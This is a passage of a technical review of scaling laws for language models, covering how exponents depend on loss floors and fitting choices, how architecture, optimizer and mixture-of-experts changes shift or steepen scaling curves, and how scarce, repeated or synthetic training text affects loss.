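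A fit without a floor therefore predicts too low a loss far beyond the data, even though its exponent is smaller. The missing floor also explains much of the apparent conflict between published exponents. Ferbach and colleagues collected results from ten earlier studies and found that nearly all the fits without a floor gave an exponent of about 0.05, including a fit to Chinchilla's data. The points they read from a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, spanning about ten orders of magnitude in compute, gave an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one.

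Fitting a curve with a floor requires estimating the floor. Published estimates for similar web text range from 1.68 to 2.01 nats. Gundlach and colleagues found that their exponents changed relatively little when they assumed different floors between 1.6 and 2.2 nats. But their models were so small that the losses were about 4 nats or more, too far above any plausible floor for the choice to matter much.

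### One slope or two?

Ferbach and colleagues trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter and fitted several formulas to the results. For models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the exponent was 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99 nats. They also fitted a sum of two power laws:

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

The fit gave an exponent of about 0.115 for the term that matters most at small scales and 0.032 for the term that matters most at large scales. The authors suggest that the familiar exponent of 0.05 may be an average over two phases, an early one with fast gains and a later one with slow gains.

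A formula like this is called a broken power law. Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier work by Caballero and colleagues, who found that the performance of neural networks often passes through several power-law ranges with smooth transitions between them. Caballero's formula multiplies a power law by one factor for each break:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Well below the scale d₁ the exponent is c₀, and well above it c₀ + c₁. The constant f₁ determines how gradual the change is. A sum of two falling power laws can only flatten as scale grows, because the slower term eventually dominates. Caballero's curve can also become steeper. Fitting either formula cannot reveal a break beyond the largest training run, because the data would not determine its position.

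The evidence for a break in Ferbach's own runs depends on whether the compute count includes embedding parameters. With embeddings included, the single law with a floor explains 99.7% of the variation in loss and the two-term law explains 99.996%. Without them, both laws explain about 99.98%. Embeddings use a larger share of the compute in small models, which can bend the curve at the small end. Kaplan and colleagues faced a similar counting choice. The choice also changes the single law's exponent, which is 0.074 with embeddings and 0.065 without them.

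The three curves stay close to each other over some range of compute, despite their very different exponents. With the constants in the paper's tables, which differ slightly from those in its text, all three formulas give a loss of 2.50 nats for the largest run. At a thousand times the compute, the formula without a floor predicts 1.86 nats, the one with a floor 1.95, and the one with two terms 1.92. The formula without a floor reaches 1.95 with about a third of the compute that the formula with a floor requires. Comparing complete curves at the scale of interest is therefore more informative than comparing exponents, which describe different things in each formula.

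### Choices that papers leave out

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, 15 of which didn't explain how they counted parameters or FLOP. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues then changed one fitting choice at a time on three datasets: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They mostly tracked the recommended split between model size and data, which shifted considerably when they dropped their models above about 100 million parameters. When they excluded runs with about 20 tokens per parameter and kept only those above or only those below, the estimated best ratio at large budgets fell on the same side. The starting guesses also mattered. On the Chinchilla data, starting from the published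 constants led back to nearly the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit. Changing the measure of error had a smaller effect. The differences followed no clear pattern, so a reader can't correct for an unreported choice by assuming it shifts the result in a known direction.

### When test scores replace loss

Many forecasts concern what models can do, and for these a forecaster needs a second fitted relation, from loss to performance on a task. Researchers call the result a downstream scaling law. One common version is

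error = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where L is the loss on a chosen sample of text and the other symbols are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this formula. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend at all.

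Ordinary changes to the setup could even reverse a comparison. The earlier study had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. The models and their answers were the same in both cases.

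Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had studied, and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one group's results but improved steadily in the other's. One difference was that the first group had offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal the one visible in the first group's results.

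The figure of 39% applies to one collection of tasks and models, and better measurement might raise it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same ability, even if they differ in size, architecture, tuning or tokenizer. But developers keep changing their training data, so over several years an accurate forecast of loss can still produce a wrong forecast of ability.

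### What a careful fit reports

Li and colleagues offer a checklist for papers on scaling laws, and the problems above suggest some additions. A reader who wants to extrapolate a published exponent should look for the following:

- The complete formula with unrounded constants, and a statement of whether the exponent describes the whole loss or only the reducible part.

- The rules for counting parameters and compute, especially whether they include embeddings.

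- The range of model sizes, and a range of tokens-per-parameter ratios with the best one well inside it.

- How the researchers set the learning rate at each size. Li and colleagues got less stable fits when they searched for the best rate separately for each run, perhaps because each search missed the true optimum by a different amount. They suggest a fixed rate or a formula based on model size.

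- The estimated floor, and how the exponent changes when the floor moves within its plausible range.

- The fitting program, its measure of error, its stopping rule and its starting guesses. Any interval should come from repeated fits that each start afresh.

- The spread of forecasts at the target scale among all constants and formulas that fit almost equally well. A narrow interval around one formula's exponent doesn't include the uncertainty about the formula.

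- For a downstream law, the text used to measure loss, the exact format of the task and a plot showing that the trend exists in that setup.

- A test on runs that are larger than any used in the fit. Li and colleagues found that most papers report no meaningful validation, and the researchers who do validate their laws mainly use this test. It has to cover a similar jump in scale to the forecast, because Kaplan's rule, too, described the models within its own range well.

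## Do better algorithms change the exponent or only shift the curve?

Even a perfectly fitted exponent describes only one training recipe, and researchers will replace that recipe with better ones during the forecast period. If each new curve runs parallel to the last, the exponent stays the same and only the level changes. If a new curve is steeper, the old exponent is out of date, and the benefit of the new method depends on how much compute a developer can use.

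### A constant gain or a growing one

Let the old method's reducible loss be A_old·C^(−a_old) and the new method's A_new·C^(−a_new). Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), such that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method trained with C. Setting the two losses equal gives

A_old·C^(−a_old) = A_new·(C/f)^(−a_new)

Dividing both sides by A_new and raising them to the power 1/a_new turns the right-hand side into f/C, so

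f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_new) · C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

If the old and new methods have equal exponents, the gain is the same at every compute budget. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows as a power law in compute. If it is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute increases, and beyond some budget the old method is better.

The C in this formula is the old method's compute. Forecasters usually know the new method's compute instead, because the new model is the one somebody actually trained. In those terms the gain is

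g(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_old) · C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

f and g are equal if the curves are parallel, but g is larger if they diverge. This is because the new method reaches a lower loss with C than the old one does, and the curves are further apart at lower losses.

### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the biggest change of architecture between 2012 and 2023. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A Transformer lets each token use information directly from the tokens before it.

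They trained one-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and two kinds of Transformer with 1.6 to 29 million, all on C4 text. The modern Transformer used components that are now standard, while the early one used an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Every model got 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run stopped before reaching the best loss for its compute. They fitted a separate learning-rate rule for each family.

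They also tried to make the comparison fair to the LSTM. Older LSTM recipes use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In a trial at one size, removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs and had a smaller exponent.

After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, they fitted power laws to the best losses from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

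| Model family | Exponent | Coefficient A | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | about 31,000× |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | about 2,400× |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | about 1,700× |

Putting the rounded constants for the LSTM and the modern Transformer into the two formulas gives these gains:

| Compute C | Gain if the LSTM uses C | Gain if the Transformer uses C |
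|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7× | 15× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26× | 91× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 93× | 540× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 365× | 3,600× |

Both figures in the last row come from the same pair of lines. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by using 3.6 × 10^19, but an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. A published gain therefore means little unless we know which model used the compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain the first way, but their totals appear to follow the second. For the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer, they report 1,309× when both models split their compute well. The second method gives about 1,400×, while the first gives only about 230×.

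### Adding up the improvements

Most other improvements were much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and moving it from after each layer's main computation to before it gave the largest gain, 1.87×. AdamW gave 1.67× over SGD, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. The learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

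Multiplying these separate gains overstates their combined effect. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7× gain, but the measured gain at the same loss was 7.9×. For the four changes between the early and modern Transformers, it predicts 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than an original Model T because the parts don't fit, and an engineer might credit the modern engine with the whole difference. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted lines gave a gain of 2.7× for the four changes, much closer to the prediction.

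To estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023, they extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that budget, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers that followed Kaplan's rule for splitting compute contributes 352×, and correcting the rule contributes another 3.7×. Improvements they treat as independent of scale contribute 2.6×, most of it from an assumed 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models. Multiplied together, these gains total about 3,360×. On a log scale, where multiplied gains add, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress over the same period could be as little as 20×.

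The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

The 88% figure also makes their division between scale-dependent and scale-independent improvements look cleaner than it is. They treat the four changes between the early and modern Transformers as a parallel shift because the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are close. But over six orders of magnitude of compute, even this small difference raises the modern version's advantage on the fitted lines from about 1.1× at 10^16 FLOP to about 2× at 1.3 × 10^22.

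### Can small models support this conclusion?

The total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, a factor of 74, when the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is made 25% smaller or larger and the changed line still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Without that condition, the total ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. This wider range is less informative because changing an exponent without changing its coefficient pivots the line around 1 FLOP. That moves the predicted reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP by roughly a quarter, which contradicts the experiments.

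The reported confidence interval for the LSTM exponent is only ±0.001, but it doesn't cover errors in tuning. Over a tenfold range of compute, the gap between exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 amounts to a 6% difference in reducible loss. If the larger LSTMs were slightly further from their best settings than the smaller ones, part of that gap would come from tuning. Gundlach and colleagues accept that wider searches might improve the LSTM's scaling. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers.

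The runs are also tiny. Training a Transformer with 29 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter uses about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the lines by nearly five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI about an earlier version of the paper that extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, called the extrapolation heroic and pointed out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. If it does, a line that is steeper at 10^17 FLOP may not stay steeper at 10^22.

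The estimate has also changed between revisions. In the November 2025 version, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The share of progress that depends on scale changed less. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, gave it as 91% at 2 × 10^23 FLOP in its summary of the earlier version. The conclusion that most of the gain came from a few scale-dependent changes is therefore more secure than the estimate of the total.

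Other estimates of the Transformer's advantage vary widely. Ho and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs and other designs using data on published models, and found a gain of 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 77× by extrapolating to 2017 compute levels. They also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP. The fitted lines give 49× or about 220× there, depending on which model uses that much compute.

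Earlier experiments on exponents also gave mixed results. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that exponents barely changed between architectures or optimizers. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech audio. These results suggest that most changes barely affect the exponent and that the move from LSTMs to Transformers was unusual.

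The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, provides a check on the smaller improvements. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the speedrun records and the 2019 model GPT-2 to estimate an efficiency gain of about 1.6× a year. Gains were similar for larger models and, if anything, slightly smaller, so there was no sign of another innovation like the Transformer. Some of the tricks probably work only near the model size contributors tuned them for.

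For 2019 to 2023, the earlier version of the paper predicted a gain of 2.85× at this scale, but the speedrun trend implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that speedrun contributors over-optimized for the benchmark, but also thinks the paper probably left out some innovations from those years.

### Progress relative to which model?

If scaling curves diverge, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases only the compute. Relative to an LSTM, the developer's efficiency gain grows by 63% a year, because the gap between the two curves widens with compute. Relative to a Transformer without mixture-of-experts layers, the gain stays at 2×, a growth rate of 0%.

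In the second formula, the gain over the old method grows only because compute grows. If compute rises by a factor of G each year, the gain rises by a factor of G^(a_new/a_old − 1). With G = 4.1 and the rounded exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the gain grows 73% a year, somewhat above the published 63%. It would grow 31% a year if compute only doubled annually, and not at all if compute stayed constant.

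A forecast of loss can be the same whichever reference is used, as long as the exponent and the efficiency trend are measured against the same one. In LSTM terms, effective compute grows by 4.1 × 1.73, or about 7.1× a year, and the matching exponent is 0.067. In Transformer terms, it grows by 4.1× a year, with an exponent of 0.093. Both give a predicted fall in ln R of 0.131 a year. A forecaster who combines the faster growth of 7.1× with the steeper exponent of 0.093 gets 0.182 a year, which is 39% too fast, because this counts the steeper slope twice. This mistake is easy to make when the efficiency trend comes from historical data and the exponent comes from an experiment on recent models.

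### Mixture-of-experts models

The figure of 0% a year relative to ordinary Transformers depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain, which later evidence contradicts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have many more parameters than a dense model without needing more operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run their own experiments on these models, but took a gain of 2× from earlier papers.

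In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute as a power law. The gain also grows as the model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts, they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP.

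To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active per token) and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, but weaker evidence that the gain keeps growing, because a slope can't be estimated from a single pair of models.

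Other estimates exceed 2×. In a *LessWrong* discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a commenter cites experiments at equal compute in which models using one eighth of their experts gained 3× and models using one thirty-second gained 6×. The former needed three times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models, and the latter needed six times as many. Comparing sparse and dense models at the same ratio of tokens to parameters therefore understates the gain, which may explain some of the lower estimates in earlier papers.

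Adding experts doesn't always change the slope. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when it should mainly change the constants.

If Tian and colleagues are right, the developer in the earlier example who only adds compute would become more efficient relative to dense Transformers as well, and the scale-dependent share of past progress would be larger than 88%.

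### Optimizers

Optimizers offer a cleaner test because researchers can swap one for another without changing the rest of the recipe. Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of treating each parameter separately. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) compares AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon and finds nearly the same exponent for all three, about 0.05 with no floor subtracted, as expected if the optimizer only shifts the curve. To reach a loss of 2.635 nats, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version.

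Fitting a separate curve to each optimizer can easily hide this pattern. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports over 250 training runs with five optimizers and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Separate Chinchilla fits gave α = 0.49 and β = 0.38 for AdamW, but 0.40 and 0.27 for Muon. These values imply compute exponents of 0.21 and 0.16, which would suggest that Muon scales much worse. But the fits determined the constants poorly. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with an error of 4,612, and a change in A could almost cancel a change in α.

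They then gave all five optimizers the same exponents and allowed each one only two multipliers, one for model size and one for data:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

With these multipliers, a model behaves as if it had ρ_N·N parameters and ρ_D·D tokens, so the compute-equivalent gain for compute-optimal models is ρ_N·ρ_D at every budget. For Muon, this product was about 2.0 in one family of models and 1.4 in the other. The largest product was about 2.4, for the optimizer SOAP. When Volkova and colleagues fitted only models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion, the shared exponents cut the error by more than half. This supports shared exponents for short extrapolations, but a small difference in slope could still matter over several orders of magnitude.

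Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best optimizers' speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. If training tokens grow in proportion to model size, this decline corresponds to an exponent about 5% smaller than AdamW's, a difference too small for most fits to detect. Wen and colleagues also found that many claims of a twofold speedup relied on a badly tuned baseline. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast.

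Tuning might also explain the shrinking gain. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for the best settings for models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, but extrapolated those settings to 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports steady gains when the settings change correctly with model size. Volkova and colleagues note that it also shows the gains can disappear when the scaling rules are wrong.

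At least one result points in the opposite direction. Ferbach and colleagues designed an optimizer called ADANA, whose memory of past updates lengthens as training continues. Its advantage over AdamW grew with scale, reaching about 1.4× in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, while Muon's advantage shrank. This growth depended on a setting that controls how strongly ADANA damps its accumulated updates. The advantage grew with scale at 0.85 but shrank at 0.75.

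Optimizers can change the exponent substantially in simple mathematical models. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied networks in which only the last layer learns. On data meant to resemble language statistically, loss fell with model size at an exponent of about 0.12 under plain gradient descent and 0.31 under a method that speeds up learning in slow directions. But gradient descent had only 2,000 steps and the other method solved the problem directly, so the comparison wasn't at equal compute. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models. In the experiments on actual language models, gains stayed between about 1.1× and 2.4×, and the slopes differed far less than they do between LSTMs and Transformers.

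### Reinforcement learning

Nobody has measured a comparable function for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) gives some reasons to expect the gain from reinforcement learning to grow with scale. Training can only reinforce successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Small models also tend to plateau at a lower level than larger models with more pretraining.

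Tillman considers this evidence suggestive and explains why a clean experiment would be difficult. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, each with its own data and settings. Much of its value probably comes from helping models with unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. The LSTM comparison was based on loss on ordinary text, which wouldn't capture this benefit.

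### What scale dependence implies for future progress

Tillman argues that scale dependence could either lower or raise expectations of future algorithmic progress. In the case for lowering them, Tillman uses the earlier version of Gundlach's results to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at constant compute came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Tillman gets 13 months by spreading the 155× gain at 10^18 FLOP over 2017 to 2025. Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which implies a doubling time of about 18 months.

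Past progress may be a poor guide to what becomes possible at larger scales, which is one reason to raise expectations. If some methods work well only above a certain compute budget, each increase in compute makes new methods useful, and these could offer more than the previous ones did. A method that gives a 3× gain today might also give 100× with more compute. Larger experiments would make such methods easier to recognize, because their advantage would be clear even against a well-tuned baseline. In small experiments, they might look worse than existing methods. For example, the fitted lines for LSTMs and Transformers cross near 10^13 FLOP, and below that point the LSTM would appear to be the better design.

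Commenters on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disagreed about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves through software alone. One thought it unlikely, because most improvements that didn't rely on growing compute had been small. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of past progress, nobody could know what a third would do. Two such changes are too few to estimate how often they occur or how large the next one will be.

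The disagreement also affects policy. Some proposals would restrict both the size of training runs and algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. Forethought argues that if much of this fall depends on growing compute, a limit on training runs would work better than its supporters expect, and restrictions on research would be less necessary. Slowing algorithmic progress while training runs kept growing would be harder, because larger runs would keep making better methods easier to find.

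## What does better or scarcer data do to the exponent?

Comparisons of architectures and optimizers usually use the same training text, but the text also changes over a forecast period. Developers may find more text of the same kind, switch to better text, or run out of new text.

More text of the same kind does not change the compute exponent κ, because κ already assumes that training tokens grow with the budget. With the published Chinchilla constants, tokens grow as C^0.55, so a developer whose compute quadruples every year needs about 2.1 times as many tokens each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts growth in the supply of web text at only 1.03 times a year. Developers can draw on the existing stock for a while, but once it runs out, the loss follows a different curve.

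### A fixed supply of text

Suppose a developer has 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and can't get more. With the published constants, the penalty for finite data stays at 0.084 nats, and only the penalty for finite model size can still shrink:

L − 1.69 = 406.4/N^0.34 + 0.084

| Parameters | Training compute | Penalty for finite size | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.034 | 0.118 | |
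| 10^13 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.015 | 0.099 | 16% |
| 10^14 | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.007 | 0.091 | 8% |

On the optimal path, each tenfold rise in compute cuts reducible loss by about 30%. With fixed data, even an infinitely large model would cut it by only 29% from its value in the first row. No constant exponent describes the fixed-data case, because the slope at any point is α multiplied by the share of reducible loss that comes from model size, and that share shrinks as the model grows. The slope falls from 0.098 in the first row to 0.053 in the second and 0.026 in the third, compared with κ = 0.154 on the optimal path.

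When the curve flattens depends on which Chinchilla fit is right. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the data penalty at 1.5 × 10^13 tokens is only about 0.03 nats. The first tenfold increase in parameters then cuts reducible loss by about 28% and the second by about 17%, compared with 34% on the optimal path. The curve still flattens, but about one order of magnitude later.

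### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on it several times. Each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and found that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data. In their formula, U unique tokens repeated r times after the first pass are worth

U·(1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−r/R\*)))

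fresh tokens, where R\* is a fitted constant. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, this is close to U·(1 + r) when r is small. If R\* is 15, for example, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and endless repetition is worth 16.

Kim and colleagues found that another epoch can hurt, whereas the formula implies that it always helps at least slightly. When they trained models on only 200 million tokens, the loss on new text began to rise after some number of epochs because the models were overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of their training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such runs too, but left most of them out of their fit. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, notes that the Chinchilla formula can't represent overfitting either, and that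 it doesn't distinguish the number of tokens a model has seen from the number of different tokens available.

Kim and colleagues restored steady improvement by raising weight decay, a setting that holds parameters close to zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. The loss then fell with model size at an exponent of 1.02, three times Chinchilla's α. But it was approaching a limit of 3.43 nats and was only about 0.04 nats above it at 1.4 billion parameters, so larger models could improve little despite the high exponent. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17 nats. By their estimate, the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. When they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the best achievable loss fell with the amount of data at an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24 for all three methods. This suggests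 that using scarce text better has the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by a constant, although each exponent was fitted to only four corpus sizes.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. For each repeated run, they looked up how much fresh text the same model would have needed to reach the same loss. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

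2.7·(D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D counts every token the model saw, including repeats. That is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300.

Chai and Xiong also calculated how best to use compute when the amount of unique text is fixed. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, model size and epochs should grow together up to 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, their fit predicts that extra compute raises the loss however the developer splits it between the two. With 1 billion unique tokens, the limit was 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, which takes 3.8 times as much compute as the first limit. They used one training recipe throughout, so heavier weight decay might raise these limits.

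Researchers disagree about how the value of repeated tokens depends on model size and on the amount of fresh text per parameter. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and concluded that repeated tokens lose value as either increases. Their constants imply that for a trillion-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, endless repetition would help only as much as enlarging the corpus by about 20%. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens gain value as fresh tokens per parameter rise, and that model size hardly matters when that ratio is held constant. They attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' method, which infers the amount of data from a fitted loss formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in the inferred amount. When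 Chai and Xiong applied this method to their own runs, the trend with tokens per parameter disappeared. Their direct measurements are more convincing, but neither group trained models anywhere near a trillion parameters.

The developer with 1.5 × 10^13 tokens could use a tenfold increase in compute by training a model with 2.5 trillion parameters for four epochs. Reducible loss would fall by 31%, about as much as on the optimal path, if repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, and by 27% if they were worth 70% as much. A further tenfold increase used only to add parameters would then cut it by only 16%. Repetition therefore postpones the flattening by roughly a tenfold increase in compute, which takes less than two years if compute quadruples annually.

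### Synthetic text

Developers can train on a language model's rewrites of a document, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, instead of repeating the original. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web text and synthetic text. At larger data budgets, models that got a third of their text from rewrites reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewrites alone gave no such speedup, and training on newly invented textbooks alone gave clearly worse results. A rewriter with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion.

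Qin and colleagues projected that paraphrases would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a model with 22 billion parameters on a mixture containing 32% rewrites and found a clear benefit. It reached a loss of 0.983 bits per byte on a broad collection of test texts, while the same model trained only on natural text reached 1.061. (Bits per byte measures loss per unit of text, so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer cuts the text up.)

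Unlike the earlier studies, Roberts and colleagues also charged for the compute that rewriting uses:

C = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of rewrites in the training text. As the model being trained grows, rewriting takes up a smaller part of the budget. The estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. A line through the best run at each budget would therefore be steeper than one through runs on natural text, even if the exponents for model size and data stayed the same. Roberts and colleagues assumed that those exponents are the same for every mixture and let only the irreducible loss vary. Their forecast for the 22-billion-parameter model, based on runs with at most a thirty-third of its compute, was within 1.1% of the result, so the assumption caused little error over that range.

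Rewrites also help when natural text is scarce. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on only 5 billion natural tokens got worse after more than about three epochs. Mixing in rewrites lowered the loss, even though the rewriter was no larger and had learned almost entirely from the same 5 billion tokens. The best share of rewrites rose from 13% when there was enough compute for three epochs to 71% when there was enough for 24. Roberts and colleagues did not count the compute used to train the rewriter.

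### Better text and the irreducible loss

If each token of a better corpus is equivalent to q ordinary tokens, the data penalty becomes B/(qD)^β. The scaling curve shifts without changing slope, and the compute-equivalent gain is q at every budget. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) adds a quality term of this general kind to the Chinchilla formula. In its experiments, adding noise to the training text reduced the effective amount of data less than proportionally.

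Better text can also lower the irreducible loss, and then the gain in effective compute depends on scale. Suppose a new corpus lowers the irreducible loss by 0.03 nats and changes nothing else, with κ at 0.154. The gain is about 2× when the reducible loss on the old corpus is 0.30, and about 10× when it is 0.10. At 0.03 the gain becomes infinite, because no amount of compute would let a model trained on the old corpus match one trained on the new corpus. Two curves with the same exponent can therefore diverge, as the curves for LSTMs and Transformers do.

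Kang and colleagues estimated the lowest floor for a mixture of one-third high-quality rewrites and two-thirds web text, and the highest for web text alone. The floor in such a fit, which Roberts and colleagues model as partly a mismatch between the training text and the test text, isn't the entropy of language in general. In their results, about a third of the average improvement from rewrites came from one of 16 test sources, a collection of code. The rewriter had trained on plenty of code, which the natural corpus mostly lacked. The rewrites made no difference on ordinary English web pages from C4.

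Changing the corpus makes losses hard to compare. If researchers test each model on held-out text from its own corpus, the loss partly reflects how predictable that corpus is. A model trained on dense educational text could have a higher loss than one trained on repetitive advertisements and still be more capable. Testing every model on the same text removes this problem but favours models whose training corpus resembles that text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data substantially shifts the relation between a model's losses on different texts, while changing the architecture or tokenizer barely shifts it. Loss is therefore a fairer way to compare architectures than to compare corpora.

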